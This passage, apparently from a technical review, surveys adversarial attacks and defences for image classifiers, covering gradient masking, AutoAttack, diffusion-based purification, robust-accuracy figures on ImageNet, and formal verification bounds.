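In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released version of the defence with up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the attack aimed for a chosen label, which it produced for 98.6% of images, and to 0.1% when any wrong label counted as success. Logit pairing had made the loss bumpier, so attacks took longer but still succeeded.

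The network they attacked was a ResNet. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks, so nobody has directly refuted the 27.9% for Inception-v3. That figure still deserves little trust, because it comes from the same method and was measured with a ten-step attack.

Multi-step training did work on other ImageNet networks later that year. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained ResNets on attacks that took 30 steps and changed each pixel by up to 16 grey levels. Training on 128 graphics processors took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152. ResNet-101 reached 49.7% accuracy under the ten-step test that Kannan and colleagues had used.

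Unlike Kannan and colleagues, Xie and colleagues trained only on attacked images and used much larger batches. Engstrom and colleagues had criticised logit pairing for including clean images in training and for using attacks aimed at chosen wrong labels. The choice of attack is unlikely to be the main problem, because Xie and colleagues also trained that way. Including clean images may matter more, but no experiment tested its effect separately.

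Xie and colleagues had noticed that a small change to an image produces strong activity in irrelevant parts of a network's intermediate layers. They added blocks that replace the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight f is larger for positions with similar features, and C scales the weights. A connection around the block preserves the original signal. The blocks raised the ResNet-152's accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7%, so most of the robustness came from the training.

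Accuracy fell from 55.7% to 42.6% when the attack ran for 2,000 steps instead of ten. These figures are also for randomly chosen target labels, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label would lower accuracy further. Even so, a network that keeps 42.6% accuracy is clearly more robust than one that drops to 0.6%.

### Robust accuracy on ImageNet now

Most researchers have since switched to testing with AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, counting any wrong label as a successful attack. None of these studies includes such a test of an adversarially trained Inception-v3. The table gives results for other networks.

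| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2, in a 2022 comparison | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| Swin-B, ten passes through the data, 2022 | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The first row comes from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). The paper's largest network, the transformer XCiT-L12, reached 47.6%. After one-step training, it had done worse than a smaller version under one of AutoAttack's attacks, but two-step training corrected this. The second row comes from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), which cut training to ten passes to save time. Another Swin-B from the same year reached 47.4%, so the training recipe can matter as much as the design.

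The last four rows come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Their training used only three PGD steps, far fewer than the 30 used in 2018, but with a quarter of the budget. Comparing these rows doesn't isolate the effect of design, because Swin-L has over four times as many weights as ResNet-101 and trained for longer with stronger augmentation (more random alterations to the training images). The figures come from 1,000 images, so each has a margin of error of about 3 points.

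The best entry on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defended networks, is also a Swin-L. After training, an extra step replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under AutoAttack for this entry. The extra step improves robustness only slightly. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced it, reports that accuracy under 50 steps of PGD rose from 61.4% to 61.8% for Swin-L and from 60.6% to 61.8% for ConvNeXt-L.

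Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the record has not improved for about two years. The best network is still vulnerable to changes of 4 grey levels on more than a third of images. This is a large improvement on undefended networks, whose accuracy under such changes is close to zero.

A network that resists small changes to an image may still classify images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two of four robust networks disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but this is weak evidence because exactly one of the two networks had to match each choice, so the average had to be 50%. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to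 make the images, provide better evidence. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same design. The adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average, with a median of 7.7. The differences ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The true loss may be larger, because many of the ordinary networks were trained with older recipes, and Bunzel deliberately didn't use the improved versions. Compared with the best ordinary classifier of any design, the average loss was 17.9 points, but that figure also reflects differences in size and training data.

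Training on attacked images lowers accuracy on clean ones, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. A robust ConvNeXt-L has an accuracy of about 78% on clean images and 60% under attack at 4/255, compared with about 84% on clean images for an ordinary one. If attacks always fool the ordinary network and all errors are equally bad, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 9% of images are attacked. The threshold is lower if errors caused by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones.

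The drawback also grows with the perturbation budget used in training. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) trained four designs on 100 ImageNet classes, with budgets that appear to be ℓ2 lengths.

| Clean accuracy after training at | Budget 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 79.3% | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 69.2% |
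| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| VGG-16 | 82.5% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 73.9% | 66.5% |

At the smallest budget, the ResNet-50 lost no clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack at that budget rose from 45.9% to 73.6%. At the largest budget, DenseNet-161 lost 7 points of clean accuracy and VGG-16 lost 16. In *RobustART* (2021), very weak adversarial training, which attacked half of each batch by only half a grey level, raised the clean accuracy of transformers and MLP-Mixers (another design without convolutions) but lowered that of convolutional networks.

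Researchers disagree about whether larger budgets must reduce accuracy. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who argued that the trade-off is inherent and not a fault of training. For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one input value, also +1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. Another 10,000 values each equal 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up these weak values gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may shift every value by 0.03 can cancel all the weak signals, so no classifier can exceed 95% accuracy under attack. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy by about 5 points in this example, however much data or computing power the defender has.

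This is the same kind of fragile but useful pattern that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but it doesn't show whether photographs resemble it. People still recognise photographs altered by 4 grey levels, so the information needed to label them must survive the attack. An accurate and robust classifier should therefore be possible at this budget, at least for images that people label reliably. But some ImageNet classes are similar breeds that may differ only in faint details.

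But Bunzel also cites Pang and colleagues (2022), who argue that accuracy and robustness are compatible under a suitable definition of robustness, and other work that reduces the loss of accuracy through better training. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, but newer designs are also more accurate without adversarial training. The gap that Bunzel measured is good evidence of how much current methods reduce accuracy, but a better method could still narrow it.

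## Defences that only hid the gradient, and how testing was repaired

Adversarial logit pairing seemed to protect ImageNet networks until researchers ran the attack for more steps. Many other defences failed in a similar way. They made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place, which is called gradient masking.

### A hidden slope in one dimension

Suppose an attacker can change an image only along one line, by t grey levels, and the right class leads by 5 − t. The label becomes wrong once t exceeds 5, and the slope of −1 tells the attacker which way to go. A defence can hide this slope in two ways:

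- Flat: the network rounds t to the nearest multiple of 4 before using it. The lead is then 5 up to t = 2, 1 from there to t = 6, and −3 beyond that. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so a gradient attack never moves.
- Jagged: the network adds a small ripple, so the lead is 5 − t + 0.5·sin(6t). At t = 0 the slope is −1 + 3 = 2, which sends the attacker the wrong way.

The label still flips at t = 6 in the flat case and by t = 5.5 in the jagged one, so the network is hardly more robust than before.

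Croce and Hein found a defended CIFAR-10 network whose logits were so large that the computer rounded nearly all the gradient values to zero. Dividing every logit by the same constant can't change the predicted label, but it made the PGD attack much more effective. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the original network at 79.7% accuracy, while the full AutoAttack set of attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

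### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker could run any black-box attack.
- Raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate.
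- An attack with no budget limit still fails on some images, although it could replace the image with a picture of something else.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

The one-step adversarially trained Inception-v3 described earlier is an example, because adversarial images made using another network fooled it more often than a single-step white-box attack did.

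These signs indicate that an attack is working badly, which can also happen on a network without a defence. In 2016, the accuracy of an ordinary Inception-v3 under the iterated attack levelled off at about 26% as the budget grew. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some networks that mask their gradients show none of them.

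### The 2018 study

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers reported robustness to white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues built new attacks that defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the designers had chosen. They distinguish three ways of hiding a gradient, each of which needs a different response.

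Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful slope, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. If g is this operation and f the classifier, the attacker runs the real g forwards but treats it as the identity when computing the gradient:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It works because g has to leave the image nearly unchanged for the classifier to recognise it. In the rounding example above, the attacker would use the slope of −1 throughout and reach t = 6 in six steps of one grey level. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. If the attacker also uses the substitute in the forward pass, the attack becomes much weaker or useless, because it is optimising against a different network.

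Other defences make random choices each time they classify an image, so one gradient reflects only one set of choices. The attacker therefore averages gradients over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation.

A few defences run a long optimisation on the image before classifying it, which can make gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues suggest writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the optimisation leaves unchanged, and searching over z instead. This was the least successful of their three techniques in practice. Against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one a generator can produce, it would have defeated a perfect version of the defence but not the real, imprecise one. A BPDA attack on the real version succeeded on 45% of images.

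Two of the nine defences were for ImageNet, and the team tested both on Inception-v3. One resizes the image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it at random to 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers had tested attacks on only a small fixed set of these combinations and said that attacking many more was computationally impossible. The team averaged gradients over random combinations and made the network give the label they had chosen for every image, with changes of about 8 grey levels. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten random trials.

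The other ImageNet defence offered five transformations:

| Transformation | How the attack got around it |
|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Averaging over random draws |
| Fewer colour levels | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | BPDA with the identity |
| Dropping random pixels and smoothly filling them in | Both |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images (quilting) | Both |

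The designers had reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest versions on a ResNet-50, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced this on Inception-v3 before attacking the defence. The change to each image had an ℓ2 norm equal to 1% of the image's own. The designers replied that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

| Defence | Tested on | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
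|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Strongest image transformation | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In its designers' own tests, a black-box attack lowered accuracy to 67% while their white-box attack left it at 80%, which was a warning sign. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, and adding the encoding lowered it. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move the image towards more probable images.

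The two defences that didn't hide gradients both used adversarial training. One was by Mądry and colleagues, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower its accuracy below the reported figure.

### Logit pairing and the choice of test

Kannan and colleagues introduced adversarial logit pairing a month after this study. They knew the study's results and followed its advice to report targeted attacks on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues object that this advice is for people testing attacks. Making a classifier produce a chosen label is harder than making it produce any wrong one, so a successful targeted attack is stronger evidence that an attack works, but resisting targeted attacks is weaker evidence that a defence does. Athalye and colleagues had made the same distinction.

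Logit pairing failed under targeted attacks too, so the number of attack steps mattered more than whether the attack was targeted. The released test code used 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss along the sign of the gradient and a random direction, and found bumps around some images much like the ripple in the one-dimensional example. Logit pairing had also lowered the loss close to these images.

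Kannan and colleagues had also found that pairing the logits of two unrelated clean images gave high robust accuracy on small images. Gradient masking is a plausible explanation, but the re-evaluation did not cover this variant. The pairing is unlikely to have improved the model's features, because the two images usually belong to different classes.

### Rules for a sound test

Athalye and colleagues drew several rules from these failures:

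1. State the perturbation class, the budget and what the attacker knows. The attacker should at least know the design and the training method and be able to query the network. A random defence may keep its draws secret, but not the distribution they come from.
2. Finish the defence first, then design an attack against it. If the defence changes afterwards, so must the attack.
3. Don't limit the attacker's computing time artificially. A defence that makes a successful attack ten times slower hasn't made the network more robust.
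4. Publish the code and the trained network.
5. Combine attacks image by image.

The last rule can greatly change the measured accuracy. If one attack fools a network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can try both.

### AutoAttack

These rules require a new attack for each defence, which takes skill and is easy to do badly. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without choosing settings. AutoAttack consists of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

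- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the standard loss. It also worked best against random defences.
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which very large logits can't flatten. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, because this usually finds more errors than simply moving away from the right class.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest harmful change instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also aims at nine classes, since considering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at each step would take too much memory.
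- Square Attack, the only one of the four that needs no gradients. It gets 5,000 queries per image.

Three defended CIFAR-10 networks from the study show why testing with one attack isn't enough. The table gives each network's accuracy under each attack. The gradient attacks run for 100 steps each.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
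| A | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| C | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On network C, FAB found no adversarial examples, while the gradient-free attack did best. Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable attack. A model's accuracy under it was never more than 12 percentage points higher than under the best single attack.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published networks with deterministic defences. Accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for 8. The remaining network scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its designers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. Most of the networks that remained robust used some form of adversarial training. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network fell only moderately, from 33.4% to 27.6%, under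 perturbations of up to 4/255.

For defences that use randomness, a modified version of AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out the FAB attack. FAB's images lie so close to the decision boundary that the classifier often labels them correctly when the defence makes a new random draw. In nine tests of random defences, accuracy was lower than reported every time, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

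AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that can't adapt to a new defence, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, cites a newer attack that does better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. It also cites 2025 work showing that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

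### Purification by diffusion models

The most prominent recent dispute over testing concerns defences that clean an image before classifying it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise step by step. DiffPure first adds noise to the possibly attacked image xₐ:

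x(t) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · noise

The defence by Nie and colleagues adds noise to an image, runs the generator's denoising steps to get a clean picture, and passes this to an ordinary classifier. If α, which sets the amount of noise, is 0.8, and pixel values run from −1 to 1 inside the generator, the noise has a standard deviation of about 57 grey levels, much larger than an attack's change of 4 grey levels. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Too much noise also destroys the content that determines the label, so the amount is a compromise.

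The method works without retraining the classifier and isn't limited to one type of perturbation. Nie and colleagues reported that its robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack was up to 7.7 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training.

AutoAttack needs the gradient through the whole defence, which is hard to compute for DiffPure because ordinary software stores every intermediate result. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that, for one diffusion model on 256 by 256 pixel images, this takes up to 25 GB of memory for only five denoising steps. DiffPure takes dozens. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. The method is exact in theory, but *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification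 from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that in practice it depends on a numerical solver that can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim had already questioned these tests in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). They recommended PGD with averaging over random draws, using a shortened version of the denoising process to approximate the gradient.

BPDA doesn't solve the problem either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the identity function is a poor substitute for a diffusion model, which visibly changes even clean images, whereas JPEG compression leaves them almost unchanged.

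### What exact gradients reveal

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes the exact gradient while storing only the image and the noise at each denoising step. The backward pass recomputes one step at a time and multiplies the derivatives together. Graphics memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps, but computing time roughly doubles.

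| Classifier behind DiffPure | Budget | Accuracy reported by Nie and colleagues | Accuracy with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | 40.9% | 22% |
| WideResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 4/255 | 44.4% | 34% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.6% | 42.8% |

BPDA left the same CIFAR-10 defence with 86.1% accuracy, at least about twice the true figure. The ImageNet results come from only 100 images and have a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the drop for the WideResNet is uncertain. Its accuracy of 34% is close to the 38.1% of an adversarially trained network of the same design, so the reported advantage of purification has disappeared. Accuracy is still above zero, so hidden gradients explain only part of DiffPure's original results.

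Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. If a tester stops as soon as one random draw gives a wrong label, some of the attack's successes are luck. Du and colleagues instead purified each finished adversarial image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. When they checked the earlier DiffAttack this way, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 61.6%, compared with the 46.9% its designers had reported.

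Other tests support the same conclusion. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, starting from 64 correctly labelled images. The attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors. Talluri reports that DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, also defeated purifiers that take a majority vote over several draws. In *TARO* (2026), a DiffBreak attack reduced the accuracy of two standard purifiers on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. That attack makes smooth, large-scale changes without the usual ℓp limit, so its result isn't comparable with those in the table above.

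### The defenders' replies

Some defenders accept the criticism and try to build better purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers as well as the weights and found that purification could then do little to remove adversarial changes. It concludes that the protection comes mainly from randomness, and proposes training the diffusion model on attacked images. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure with full gradients before proposing its own purifier. *TARO* reports that its purifier stays substantially more robust than the standard ones under DiffBreak.

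*NADD* (2026) uses a generator that needs only 38 steps, which makes full gradients practical to compute in its tests. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) purify images by restoring the relations between patches that an attack disturbs, and report the best results so far on several datasets, including ImageNet.

Tests still vary in strength. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) ran 200 attack steps against its purifier on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, because of the computation required. The released code for logit pairing also used 20 steps by default, which was far too few to test that defence. The purifier's ImageNet results therefore deserve less trust than its CIFAR-10 results.

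A similar doubt affects a random defence that doesn't use purification. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, trained a network of coupled oscillators that kept 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the random version of AutoAttack. They also checked for gradient masking with black-box attacks, transferred adversarial images and PGD attacks of up to 100 steps. They report 71.3% for DiffPure under the same test, but exact gradients and repeated sampling reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 42.8%. The test that ranks the new network first therefore overrates DiffPure, and an attack designed for the oscillators would be better evidence.

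## Bounds on the smallest harmful change, computed from the network

Even a well-run attack can miss a harmful change. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it invalid to infer that a network is robust from a failed attack, because an attack tries only some of the allowed changes and robustness is a claim about all of them.

The minimum distortion of an image is the size of the smallest change that alters its label. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on it, since the smallest harmful change can't be larger than one already found. A guarantee needs a lower bound, which is a distance within which provably no change alters the label. Across a test set, the true robust accuracy lies between the share of images with a proven guarantee and the share that survive attack. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) tries to narrow this range by improving the proofs.

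### A bound from the steepest slope

Let f_c be the logit of the class that the network chooses and f_j the logit of another class j. The label stays the same as long as the lead f_c − f_j is positive for every j. Suppose that near the image this lead never changes by more than L_j per unit of distance. L_j is then a Lipschitz constant of the lead, and a change δ can't lower the lead by more than L_j times its own size:

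f_c(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x) − f_j(x) − L_j·‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive if ‖δ‖ is less than the lead divided by L_j. This has to hold for every wrong class, so no change can alter the label if

‖δ‖ < min over j ≠ c of [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / L_j

L_j is the maximum size of the lead's gradient in the region. For ℓ2 changes, size means Euclidean length. For ℓ∞ changes, it means the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, because the attacker can change every input value by the full budget at once. If L_j is valid only within a distance R of the image, the guarantee can't extend beyond R.

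The two-value classifier from the earlier examples has a lead of 5 and slopes of 2 and −1. The bound is 5/3 ≈ 1.67 grey levels for ℓ∞ changes and 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 for ℓ2 changes. Both equal the true minimum distortion because a linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere. In a deep network the slopes vary, but the bound is calculated as if the steepest one continued to the boundary, so the true distance is usually longer.

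Here is a made-up case with more classes, where the network chooses "tabby cat" with a logit of 9:

| Wrong class | Logit | Lead of "tabby cat" | L_j for ℓ2 changes | Lead divided by L_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Lynx | 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Guacamole | 3 | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |

No change with an ℓ2 length below 0.30 can alter the label. "Guacamole" sets this limit, although it has the lowest logit, because the predicted class's lead over it can shrink fastest. On an image of Inception-v3's size, a change of length 0.30 spread evenly over all values shifts each by only 0.15 grey levels, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store.

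L_j is hard to find. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no efficient general method is known. Multiplying the layers' constants is easy but gives far too large a number. With AlexNet's product of about 790,000, a lead of 10 guarantees a radius of only 10/(√2 · 790,000), or about 0.000009. (The √2 appears because the difference between two logits can change by up to √2 times the length of the change in all the logits.) Even changing one colour value by one grey level has a length of 0.004, over 400 times this radius, so the guarantee rules out no harmful changes.

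Better bounds exist for small networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes constants that provably hold in a small region around an image, and tests them on networks that classify MNIST digits.

### CLEVER: estimating the slope by sampling

CLEVER, by Weng and colleagues, replaces the proof with a statistical estimate, which makes it fast enough for Inception-v3:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image.
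2. Compute the size of the lead's gradient at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which takes 512,000 gradients for one image and one target class.
4. Fit a distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as L_j.
5. Divide the lead by L_j. If the result is above 5, report 5.

Step 4 relies on extreme value theory. The maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end a:

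G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 above that

G(y) is the probability that a maximum is at most y, b sets the width, and c sets the shape. The fitted a can be higher than any gradient in the sample, which is its advantage over taking the largest one.

In a statistical test, the reverse Weibull distribution was a good fit for nearly all images. That is weak evidence that a is right, because the sampling can miss a small region with very steep slopes. In 268,203 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so nearly all points drawn uniformly from the ball are about 5 away from the image, roughly eight times as far as the average adversarial example. Hardly any samples come from the short stretch between the image and a typical adversarial example.

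For random target classes, the table compares the average scores with the ℓ2 lengths of the changes that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on the same images.

| Network | CLEVER score | Change found by attack | Images whose score exceeded the attack's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |

A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of a change that has already caused a misclassification. For Inception-v3, the CLEVER score exceeded that size on 23% of the images, so it is an estimate and not a guarantee. Weng and colleagues say that the excess was fairly small and that the scores align well with the results of attacks, but here the scores and the attacks rank the three networks in opposite orders.

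For ℓ∞ changes, the score never exceeded the attack's result but was much further below it. Inception-v3's average score was 0.002, about half a grey level, compared with 3.1 grey levels for iterated FGSM. Weng and colleagues suggest that such a gap may mean a better attack exists, and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack had already succeeded with smaller changes.

### The objection from gradient masking

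Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a counterexample by adding a step to an ordinary vulnerable network that rounds its input to 255 steps before the first layer. The network works almost as before, but its gradient is now zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random points almost never hit. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of zero and gives the network the highest possible score.

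The bound requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. The constant is then finite but huge, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a point on them arbitrarily small. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can have a similar effect without any warning to the user. Goodfellow concludes that an estimate of the bound is not an actual bound.

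Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answer that the score is a tool for designers, who know what their network does to its input. A designer can treat the rounding as the identity when computing gradients, as in the BPDA attack. When the paper applied this method to a DenseNet-121 with two input transformations that hide the gradient, the transformations no longer raised the score. For random targets, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with colours reduced to 3 bits and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

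This fix handles a rounding step that the designer knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It doesn't help when training itself has distorted the loss without anyone noticing, as happened with the one-step adversarially trained Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues expect random sampling to escape such local distortions, but nothing guarantees that the samples will fall outside them.

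### Proving that no harmful change exists

A verifier takes a network, an image and a limit on how much the image may change, and tries to prove that no change within the limit alters the label. Most verifiers use the fact that ReLU, the usual nonlinearity, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the check is easy, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

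*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) lists the main exact methods. Some use a logic solver, some represent the neurons' on/off states as integer variables in an optimisation problem, and others track the set of possible values through the network. In the worst case, an exact method's running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2018, Weng and colleagues estimated that one image could take up to a few hours on a network of a few hundred neurons.

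Faster methods compute limits on what each unit can do. Suppose an attacker can change two values by a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the network has two units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a − b), lead = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

- Interval bounds follow the lowest and highest value of each unit. Both units can reach 2, so the lead is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This proves nothing.
- Linear bounds enclose each unit between straight lines. Between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most (z + 2)/2. The sum h₁ + h₂ is then at most a + 2, which is at most 3, so the lead is at least −0.5.
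- Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If both units are on, their sum is 2a. If one is on, it is a + b or a − b, and if both are off, it is zero. The sum never exceeds 2, so the lead is at least 0.5 and the label is safe.

Interval bounds fail here because they allow h₁ and h₂ to equal 2 at the same time, although h₁ reaches 2 only when b = 1 and h₂ only when b = −1. Linear bounds keep b as a variable, so it cancels out, but they still overestimate each unit's range. These errors accumulate with depth because each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before. With a larger input, a unit can depend on many colour values, which gives it a wide range even when each value moves only slightly. More units could then be either on or off, which multiplies the number of cases.

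*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) compared an interval method with linear bounds on an adversarially trained residual network with 311,000 neurons. At a budget of half a grey level, the interval method proved none of 768 images safe, while linear bounds proved 651 safe, with a median time of 11.7 seconds.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN won the last two rounds of the yearly competition for these tools, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses gradient steps to tighten the bounds. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main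 track, either with a proof or with a counterexample.

The largest image classifier in 2026 was VGG-16, which has almost six times as many weights as Inception-v3. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 problems, but some allowed changes to only a single pixel, and the benchmark's description gives no size limit for changes in those that allowed the whole image to change. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) had covered even less on VGG-16, checking only short stretches of the straight line between an image and one particular adversarial example.

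Robustness proofs over whole test sets at the usual perturbation budgets are for much smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks with seven layers each, trained with interval bounds, which makes proofs easier. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data and budget | Width | Clean accuracy | Proved accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
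| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

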